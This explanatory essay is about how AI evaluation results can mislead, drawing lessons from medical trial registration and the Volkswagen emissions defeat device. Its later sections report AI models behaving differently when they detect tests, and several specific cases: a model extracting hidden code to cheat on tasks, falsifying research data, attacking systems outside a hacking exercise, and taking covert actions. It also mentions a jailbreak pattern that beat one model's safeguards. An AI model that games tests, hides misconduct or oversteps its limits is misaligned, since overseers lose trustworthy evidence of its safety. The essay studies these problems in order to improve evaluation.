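Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a strict limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. LMArena, now called Arena, has adopted neither proposal. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple variants, and Arena sends the private results only to them. Arena labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. Those votes eventually correct a score that was high by luck, but people see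 the preliminary score on launch day.

The rules about which model counts are stricter. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is fully public must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, and Arena removes the score if the released model is different. Once Arena begins testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Under these rules, the experimental Maverick could have kept its place only if Meta had released that version. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose the standing instructions for a public model under test, but the current version does not include this option.

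Arena now has customers among the companies it ranks. LMArena's *New Product* announced in September 2025 that the company would sell evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a January 2026 press release, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs Arena works with. These relationships give Arena a reason to avoid rules that its largest customers would dislike, much as credit raters had, though they don't show that fees have affected any ranking.

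### One scoring rule, three results

A developer or evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates how long a software task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Rejecting successes gained through shortcuts roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4, to about 6 hours. The same decision mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

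| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. But its standard method counted cheating as failure, so its default did not depend on the results. A developer without a default could have quoted 11 hours to show that the model was safe, or 270 hours to show how capable it was.

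Sometimes a change in scoring is just a correction. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's overall index rose from 36 to 43, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

### Do developers' scores survive a rerun?

Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with published scores. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The seven scores that developers published themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, a gap that chance could easily produce. Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. However, the comparison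 covers a single, well-known benchmark of short questions, where the harness probably matters less than in long programming tasks.

A wider comparison, *Close, But How Close?*, published by the research programme SPAR in March 2026, found a larger gap. It matched 194 pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and the developer's score was 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. The figure is rough, because an AI model helped decide which scores were comparable and the project's audit listed 27 methodological problems. SPAR's *How We Built This* also calls a gap of 0.2 points typical, which contradicts the 5.0-point average.

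Individual gaps can be much bigger. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer said that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch measured about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the higher score probably came from a version with more computing power than the one on sale, and that Epoch had used a newer edition of the problems. OpenAI's results published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, but the company announced the higher one.

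In September 2026 OpenAI raised some of its Astra model's scores between the first and final versions of the launch post. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that the new numbers were OpenAI's best estimates for the model that customers could use. That may well be true, but the average gap in SPAR's comparison is also about that size, so developers could produce such a gap by rerunning only the tests with disappointing results.

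*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each score with who reported it and marking those that only the developer has reported. Many scores would get that mark, since only 8 of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation.

### When the developer wants a low score

By the same arithmetic, the lowest of 27 equally noisy scores in a hazard evaluation would be about 20 points too low. But a developer can get a low score without running the test 27 times if it stops looking for better ways to draw out the dangerous skill.

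OpenAI's playbook for evaluation reports, published in May 2026, describes several ways this can happen. A model may refuse dangerous tasks that it is able to do, so reports should state how many refusals affected the result. Testers may also try only simple attacks on a model's safeguards. When experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, they found one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a custom harness to reuse it automatically. A tester typing in requests one at a time might have reported that the safeguards were much stronger.

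A low success rate can be falsely reassuring too. If a model succeeds at an attack 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, a success costs about $250 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost where testers can measure success over repeated attempts.

A developer can also move the threshold. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 55%. The developer's staff look at the tasks again, decide that they were too easy and raise the threshold to 70%. They may be right, but they would probably not have looked again if the model had scored 45%. A developer can also run five hazard evaluations and publish four. Neither practice leaves a trace unless someone recorded the threshold and the list of tests beforehand.

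Even published reports often omit the details readers need to spot weak elicitation. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues graded scored an average of 0.35 out of 2 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, such as time and computing power.

### What a registered AI evaluation would contain

OpenAI's playbook lists what a report should state once the work is finished, including the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating. A registered evaluation would settle most of this before anyone saw results. It would record:

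- the claim under test, such as the most that a model can do with strong help, how it compares with a rival, or how well its safeguards hold;
- the exact version of the model, whether its safety filters are on, and how many other variants the developer has tested;
- the tasks, or for secret tasks a digital fingerprint that would later reveal any change;
- the harness, tools, budget and number of attempts, with a rule for when to stop trying to improve the result;
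- how to score cheating, refusals and broken tasks;
- for a hazard evaluation, the threshold and what the developer will do if the model crosses it;
- a date for publishing the result, whatever it is.

METR's practice already resembles registration. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose and adjust the harness on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set and review suspicious successes. This separates exploration from measurement. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public if it can "stand behind" the figure, so it still has some discretion. Arena's rule that nobody can stop the test of a public model is another element of registration, though it doesn't cover private variants.

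A developer can easily run a test in private before registering it, so registration would work best where an outsider holds the tasks or counts the attempts. Arena, for instance, knows how many variants each company has tested. It could publish that number beside the score without revealing any private result, and readers could then allow for luck.

Somebody also has to refuse unregistered results, as medical journals did. Journals have little power over AI developers, who publish on their own websites. But leaderboards could decline to list unregistered scores, government agencies and large companies could ignore them when deciding what to buy, and the auditors required by the new state laws could decline to treat them as evidence. This might be enough for capability benchmarks, since developers want people to see high scores. Hazard evaluations are harder, because a developer may be happy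 to publish nothing. Refusing unregistered hazard results only works if a law or a contract requires the developer to submit results.

### Plans in a field that changes every few months

The main objection to registration is that methods change too fast. A plan written in March may specify a harness that is obsolete by June, and models cheat in ways nobody expected. METR often has to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. In a hazard evaluation, sticking to the old plan could mean ignoring a new technique that makes the model more dangerous.

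Dated amendments answer much of this objection. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, it announced the change and retested models on them. On 3 March 2026 it recorded that it had corrected a statistical mistake. On 8 May it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. When it published the results for GPT-5.6 Sol seven weeks later, that warning had already given readers a reason to distrust the figures of 71 and 270 hours.

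A developer can amend its evaluation plan in its own favor after seeing the results, and medical researchers often changed their main outcomes without telling readers. The developer should therefore state with each amendment whether the team had already seen results. If it had, the report should give the score under both the old rule and the new one. Readers can also consider whether the change favors the developer. A developer that amends its plan to push a model harder in a hazard evaluation is working against its own interest, but one that cuts the budget or raises the danger threshold should explain why.

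## Checking that what passed the test is what people use: vehicle emissions

A registered plan can name the exact product to be tested, but the product may still behave differently in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog, in regulators' laboratory tests. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

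### Approval in the laboratory

Before a company can sell a new car model, a regulator has to approve it. In Europe, a national authority grants *type approval* to a model after tests on one or a few examples, and the approval covers every later car of the same type. The carmaker usually chooses and pays the test house that runs or witnesses the tests. In the United States, the carmaker runs most of the tests itself and sends the results to the EPA.

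The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015), a non-profit research group, compared the US and European testing systems just after the Volkswagen scandal broke. It reported that the EPA repeated the carmaker's tests on about 15% of vehicles, while European authorities repeated none. US results were also public, unlike European ones.

In the laboratory, a driver runs the car on rollers and follows a set schedule of speeds, called a drive cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The cycle that Europe used until 2017 lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres.

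A car emits more when it climbs or accelerates hard, so regulators fix the cycle to make results comparable between cars. But without breaking any rule, engineers who know the cycle can tune an engine to run cleanest at the speeds and temperatures in the test and do less to reduce emissions in other conditions.

A *defeat device* is a design feature that makes a product perform better in tests than in use. Emissions laws define the term more narrowly, because they let carmakers weaken emissions controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine from damage. Carmakers and regulators therefore often disagree about whether a feature is illegal.

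Carmakers gain a lot by weakening a diesel car's emissions controls. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of the equipment that removes NOx from a two-litre car's exhaust at $360 or $800, depending on the type. An inferior version that works only in the laboratory can save hundreds of dollars a car. Drivers can't see NOx but do notice their fuel bills, and letting the engine produce more NOx can also improve fuel economy by 2% to 5%.

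### The warning from truck engines

The EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) lists earlier cases, including one against Volkswagen in 1973 and one against seven makers of heavy truck engines in 1998. The truck engines met the limits on the laboratory cycle, but during steady highway driving their electronics switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. The makers settled with the government.

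After that case, regulators began testing truck engines on the road. West Virginia University won a contract for such tests in the late 1990s and built what its news service, WVU Today, calls the first mobile on-board system for measuring diesel emissions.

US regulators did not set similar on-road limits for cars. Cars still had none in 2017, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). So when Volkswagen's engineers were designing a new diesel for the US market in 2006, they could expect the official tests to follow the published cycles.

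### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed a statement of facts with the US Justice Department. According to the statement, the supervisors in charge of the new engine realised that they could not meet the stricter NOx limit due in 2007 and still attract enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that compared the car's driving with the official test cycles. The software ran the emission controls fully if the driving matched and cut them back if it didn't.

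Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

By 2012 some of the cars were breaking down. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. Instead of removing the defeat device, they made it more precise by having it check the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to cars that customers already owned and told them and the regulators that the update was an improvement. (Some AI models also recognise tests, though nobody has to program them to.)

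The laboratory readings were still accurate. The instruments worked, and the cars tested were the same as those on sale, so an auditor who checked the equipment and paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

### Three cars on the road in California

Evidence from Europe suggested that many diesel cars weren't clean in real driving, and the ICCT wanted to find out for European governments whether they could be. It expected diesel cars built to stricter US rules to be cleaner, and in 2013 the West Virginia team tested three of them. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to a talk by the researcher who carried out the road tests (Thiruvengadam, 2019).

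The team fitted each car with a portable version of laboratory equipment and drove it on five Californian routes, which covered a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these NOx results, which the table gives as multiples of the legal limit:

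| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C (BMW) | Not part of these tests | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The researchers also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit. All the road tests started with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, since diesels usually emit the most NOx just after a cold start.

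These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Car B met the limit when cruising on flat highway, and the BMW exceeded it on the mountain road. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. But cars A and B had been well below the limit in the laboratory test, so ordinary variation could hardly explain why they exceeded it by so much on the road. The BMW's results also suggested that a diesel could stay within the limit in most driving.

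### Sixteen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees saw the results before the researchers published their report in May 2014. In April, they briefed a supervisor on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the defeat device. Several supervisors decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

In October 2014 Volkswagen employees told California's regulator that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference between road and laboratory emissions. That December the company began recalling nearly 500,000 US cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem.

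California retested repaired cars in May 2015 and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. Its engineers also changed the laboratory test by repeating one part of the standard cycle. NOx rose as the test went on, which shouldn't happen once an engine and its exhaust system are warm.

Meanwhile the regulator was still relying on what carmakers told it. On 24 March 2015 Audi employees said that the group's larger diesels did not have the same problem. This was false, but California approved the new models the next day.

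The regulators got an explanation after they threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California regulators that the cars treated emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September. The Justice Department's statement covers about 585,000 cars sold in the United States, and Yacobucci cites reports of 11 million worldwide.

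### How common was the problem?

Other diesels performed much worse on the road than in the lab, and European officials had evidence of this before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined road data on 15 diesel cars, from 97 trips covering 6,400 kilometres, and found that their NOx emissions averaged about seven times Europe's latest limit. Most of the European data came from members of the working group that was already drafting a road test for the European Commission.

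European governments retested cars themselves after Volkswagen's admission. Britain's transport department tested 37 popular diesels in 2016. Those approved under the newest standard, Euro 6, averaged about 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, over six times the laboratory limit of 80. The department found no software like Volkswagen's in other companies' cars. Excess emissions were a much smaller problem in petrol cars, though Bernard and colleagues cite a later British test in which a petrol Nissan Qashqai emitted more than eight times the limit.

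High emissions on the road can come from a defeat device, legal tuning or demanding driving on a cold day. Bernard and colleagues tried to separate these causes in two Mercedes C-Class diesels by changing one condition at a time. One car's emissions were 15% below the limit in the official laboratory test, but ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 times the limit on four drives along the same route. The other car's emissions reached about 20 times the limit in a laboratory when the researchers combined a warm engine, freezing air and a more demanding city cycle.

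They concluded that both cars probably had several defeat devices, triggered by conditions such as outdoor temperature, and that most if not all makers of diesel cars in Europe had used some kind of defeat device. Carmakers replied that they had to reduce the emission controls to protect the engine. European authorities had little expertise to challenge this explanation and usually accepted it. US regulators had issued six documents explaining when it was valid, and did not accept poor-quality parts as an excuse.

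The ICCT later estimated that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe in 2025, out of about 53 million sold between 2009 and 2019. It classed the emissions of 11 million as extreme. These estimates show how much pollution the official tests missed, but how many carmakers broke the law depends on what the law counts as a defeat device.

### Moving the test onto the road

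Since September 2017, new European models have also had to pass a road test with portable instruments. Because traffic and weather vary, regulators at first allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel. They later tightened this to about 1.4 times. The average Euro 6 diesel in Britain's 2016 tests emitted three times the looser limit, so carmakers had to improve their cars to keep selling them.

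Road tests haven't eliminated excess emissions. The ICCT reports that some diesels approved under the strictest standards still emit two to four times the limit. That is lower than the worst earlier results, but the figures come from different cars in different conditions, so we can't tell from them how much road tests reduced emissions. Carmakers faced lawsuits and a collapse in trust at the same time, which may also have led them to cut emissions.

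A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise than a laboratory cycle, but it also has published rules. These limit the temperature, the speeds and the length of the trip, and a carmaker can tune its cars to those limits. The EPA and California also run their own road tests and keep the methods secret so that carmakers can't prepare for them.

### Retesting cars that people already own

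US carmakers had to retest customers' cars long before the scandal. ICCT's 2015 comparison reports about 2,000 such tests, on cars driven roughly 16,000 or 80,000 kilometres. The EPA tested a few dozen more cars each year at its own laboratory. According to Yacobucci, neither programme detected a problem with Volkswagen's diesels.

These programmes could catch a carmaker that had prepared a special car for the first test, or one whose emission controls wore out early, but not a defeat device installed in every car, because the software in customers' Volkswagens also detected the standard cycle. In Gujarat the back-checks could repeat the auditors' readings because a chimney's emissions don't change when someone measures them. A retest of a product that can detect the test also has to change the test conditions.

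The European Union now requires each member country to carry out a minimum number of independent checks each year, roughly one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can test cars too. This gives someone other than the original test house a reason to look for faults. Other bodies should be able to test as well because a national authority that finds a fault may have to admit that its own approval was a mistake.

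Since September 2020, European authorities have also had the right to see a car's software. Inspecting it is slow because an engine computer can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The expert who found Volkswagen's defeat device in the code already knew roughly what to look for. Bernard and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measurements on the road.

### Roadside sensors and fuel meters

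Testing one car thoroughly takes days, so regulators need a way to decide which cars to test. A roadside sensor shines a beam of light through the exhaust of passing cars and estimates the pollutants in it, while a camera records the number plate. Each reading lasts less than a second, so a clean car that is accelerating hard may appear dirty. Averaging thousands of readings of the same model removes most of that variation.

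The carmaker doesn't choose which car is measured, who drives it or when, and the car has no obvious way to detect the sensor in time to change how it runs. The ICCT and the FIA Foundation, a motoring charity, set up the TRUE Initiative in 2017 to collect this kind of independent data, and researchers have used the data to estimate the pollution from diesel cars with suspicious emissions. Bernard and colleagues recommend screening cars with the sensors and following up with full tests.

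European regulators chose to measure the fuel use of every new car continuously. Official fuel figures come from the same laboratory tests as emissions figures, and they had become steadily less realistic. By the ICCT's estimates, drivers of new European cars used about 9% more fuel than the official figure in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. The test cycle barely changed in that time, and carmakers had strong reasons to lower the official figure because car taxes and their own climate targets depended on it.

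Europe introduced a longer and more demanding laboratory cycle in September 2017. In records kept by German drivers, the gap between official and actual fuel use fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, but grew to about 14% for those registered in 2022. The 2018 figure may overstate the new cycle's accuracy, because regulators planned to base later climate targets on the early results, which gave carmakers a temporary reason to declare high fuel use. Even so, the growth after 2018 suggests that a better test helps only for a while if carmakers know it in advance.

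New European cars have had to carry a fuel meter since 2021, and authorities collect the readings. In the European Commission's first analysis, petrol cars registered that year used about 24% more fuel than their official figures, and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol or a charged battery, used about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because owners charged them less often than the official calculation assumed. Laboratory tests could not have shown how often owners would charge their cars.

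The meters only report the gap, so they have not yet closed it. The carmaker being measured also builds the meters and writes their software. But a driver who keeps petrol receipts can check the reading, so a carmaker would struggle to falsify millions of readings unnoticed.

### What counts as a defeat device in 2026

Courts in the European Union have interpreted the ban broadly. In 2022 the EU's top court considered Volkswagen software that kept emission controls fully active only within a certain range of outdoor temperatures. It said that a device that meets the NOx limits only within that range is in principle a defeat device (Insurance Journal, 2022).

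Carmakers then argued that the authorities had approved their cars. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) rejected this defence. The court held that an approval doesn't necessarily mean the authority agreed with the carmaker that a device was legal. However, the judgment lets national courts limit a buyer's compensation to 15% of the car's price, as long as that is adequate for the loss.

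A British court took a much narrower view on 10 July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants against several carmakers. The High Court held in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and that its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. The two sides agreed that these cars, built between 2012 and 2017, didn't have to meet the laboratory limits outside the test.

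The judge examined 20 sample cars. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), count three with illegal devices, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. The court added that it would have found more violations under a broader definition, including at least one by each of the leading manufacturers in the trial. Much of the disagreement between British and EU courts is therefore about what the law means, and the same measurements can lead to opposite verdicts.

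In October, the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that they would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day says they intend to.

The judgment also shows how hard it is to prove from outside that a car has a defeat device. The court found road tests difficult to interpret and was not entirely satisfied with any of the methods for isolating the effect of one software setting. A law that set an emissions limit for ordinary driving would avoid much of this argument, because a regulator would only have to show that the car exceeded the limit.

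In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors on 21 January 2026 to drop criminal cases over devices that owners buy to disable their diesels' emission controls. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that this could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The government can still bring civil cases. Although the order concerns tampering with vehicles already in use rather than cheating by carmakers on approval tests, tampering also makes vehicles pollute more than the ones that passed. A 2020 EPA study estimated that owners had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over a decade.

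The EPA also proposed weaker rules for new truck engines in July 2026. *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the proposal would cancel a planned extension of the warranty on emission controls, so manufacturers would be responsible for them for less time than planned. The EPA had not finalized the rule by mid-November.

### Why outsiders could catch Volkswagen

The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its diesels, because anyone could buy, rent or borrow one, and the company had no say in who drove it or where. Volkswagen also couldn't quietly replace the cars once it heard about the study. When it changed the software, it had to recall the cars, and California could test them again.

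The researchers were also measuring a physical quantity. A gram of NOx is the same on a mountain road as on laboratory rollers, so they could compare their results directly with the legal limit. Experts disagreed about why cars emitted so much NOx, and in Britain they argued about it in court for months, but few disputed that the cars had emitted it.

The researchers used their own portable instruments, which they checked against a laboratory system before relying on them. They took readings at the exhaust pipe, so Volkswagen's software could change how much NOx the car emitted but could not falsify the readings.

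These conditions allowed the researchers to find the discrepancy, but they had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year and confessed only when it was about to lose the right to sell its next cars.

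## AI models that behave differently under test

Unlike Volkswagen's diesels, most leading AI models stay on computers controlled by the developer, and customers use them over the internet. The developer can quickly replace a model, and customers may not notice. The developer may also have tested a different version from the one customers use, or the same version with different settings. Even if the tested model and the one in use are identical, the model may detect the test and behave differently.

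### When the tested model isn't the one in use

Meta's customised Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena was an unusually clear mismatch between the model tested and the model released. Most mismatches come from ordinary product decisions, and developers often disclose them. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computing power for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats safety results for the standard model as "strong proxies" for Pro, though OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could matter.

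One name can also cover several models. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, the July versions stayed in use in some products, including its coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, it ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most usage is at those settings. The results are therefore a better guide to typical conversations than to those of a determined user who picks a higher setting.

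A model's test results also depend on the instructions it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tasks in simulated workplaces. The rate fell to 8.0% when the model had the instructions that users get by default, which tell it when to ask for approval.

Outside evaluators often test a version that isn't quite finished. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra. Models also change after release. OpenAI warns that the scores it reports for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

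### A defeat device that nobody designed

A model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that someone is testing it, and this may change how it behaves. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus suggested during a task that someone had inserted part of the prompt "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

Evaluation awareness can have the same effect as a defeat device, and repeating the test gives the same misleading result. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, and an expert could find it in the code. A model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no such code, and nobody may have intended the behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes this awareness as a by-product of a model's general ability to reason about its circumstances, which also helps it with ordinary work.

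Studies of Olmo 3 fit this explanation. The model's developer publishes versions from several stages of training, so researchers can compare them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the model distinguished tests from real use internally before it had been trained to answer users. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasoning mentioned tests much more often after a later training stage that rewarded correct answers.

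A defeat device makes a product look better, whereas a model's awareness of being tested can make it look better or worse. A model that detects a test may behave more carefully, or it may behave more recklessly because it treats nothing in the simulation as real. A developer could train a model to behave well only in tests, but signs of awareness are not evidence that it did. As with weak elicitation, though, the developer has little reason to investigate a reassuring result.

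### Measuring awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simplest way to measure test awareness is to have another AI model read this reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. System cards mostly report this count, which misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words.

Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model on how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

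These scores depend on the choice of questions and transcripts. For instance, every model judged real conversations with Claude models to be more genuine than those with other companies' models. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

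The third method uses the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A *probe*, a simple formula fitted to examples, uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. Heidari and colleagues found such a signal in all six open-weight models they examined. At least 93.9% of each model's answers expressed no awareness of being tested, and the strength of the signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases for its Mythos Preview model and spoken awareness in 0.8%. Counting only the answers that mention a test can therefore greatly underestimate awareness, although a probe may partly detect the format of test questions instead.

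### What the 2026 system cards report

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It gave the model reason to believe that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered all the questions correctly in two question sets and 99.6% in a third. But in 52% of samples from the third set, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being tested. That figure was 0% when Apollo left out the incentive to do badly, so the incentive probably made the test recognizable.

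OpenAI calls the answers reassuring but warns against reading too much into them. They show that GPT-5.5 did not underperform in this test, but not what it would do if it believed the threat was real.

Apollo has also reported how often each new model's reasoning across its tests showed awareness of being evaluated. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Forkast, a news site, and the others from OpenAI's system cards.

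| Model | Samples showing awareness | Comparison model in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.1% | GPT-5.4: 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | GPT-5.5: 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum reasoning effort) | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |

The reports give three different awareness rates for GPT-5.5, from 22% to 43%, so comparing figures from different reports is unreliable. In Astra's own report, Astra showed more awareness than GPT-5.5.

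Astra also behaved much better than its predecessor. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because its awareness of being tested was high and the testing period was short. Apollo had drawn a similar conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card is quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

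The UK AI Security Institute met the opposite problem when it gave Astra a difficult simulated hacking exercise. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

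### Does awareness change what models do?

Sceptics can point out that awareness often makes no measurable difference. GPT-5.5's answers didn't get worse in Apollo's test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured 140 effects of framing harmful requests differently across 37 open-weight models. Only 21 were statistically significant, although in some cases the share of requests a model agreed to rose by up to 30 percentage points.

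Some experiments may also exaggerate the effect of test awareness. In the open-weight model QwQ-32B, Feng and colleagues suppressed the internal units most associated with remarks about tests. The remarks nearly disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. However, losing the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half came from the same units' direct contribution to refusing, so experiments that suppress awareness may also be reducing the model's caution directly.

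The strongest evidence that awareness of being tested does change a model's behavior comes from OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as concealing important information, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a paper by researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that stated awareness of being tested also inflates the measured safety of newer open-weight models.

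An average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it reasoned that a request was testing its ability than when it reasoned that the request was testing its limits. A high rate of test awareness therefore doesn't invalidate a result by itself, but evaluators can't assume that awareness is harmless just because it had no effect on another model or test.

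### Building tests from real use

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Adding realistic detail may not be enough, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using real tasks.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Each model was given the earlier conversation and produced a new final turn. Another model simulated the responses of outside tools, so the test could not damage real systems. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's.

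The simulation was good but imperfect. When asked to pick the real run from a pair, a judge model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had shown awareness, Astra's advantage was about 57%, which supports the sceptics.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently under test, though. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned to write code in a particular style more often during tests. After they eliminated every detected remark about tests from one model's reasoning, it still used the style 7 percentage points more often during tests. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

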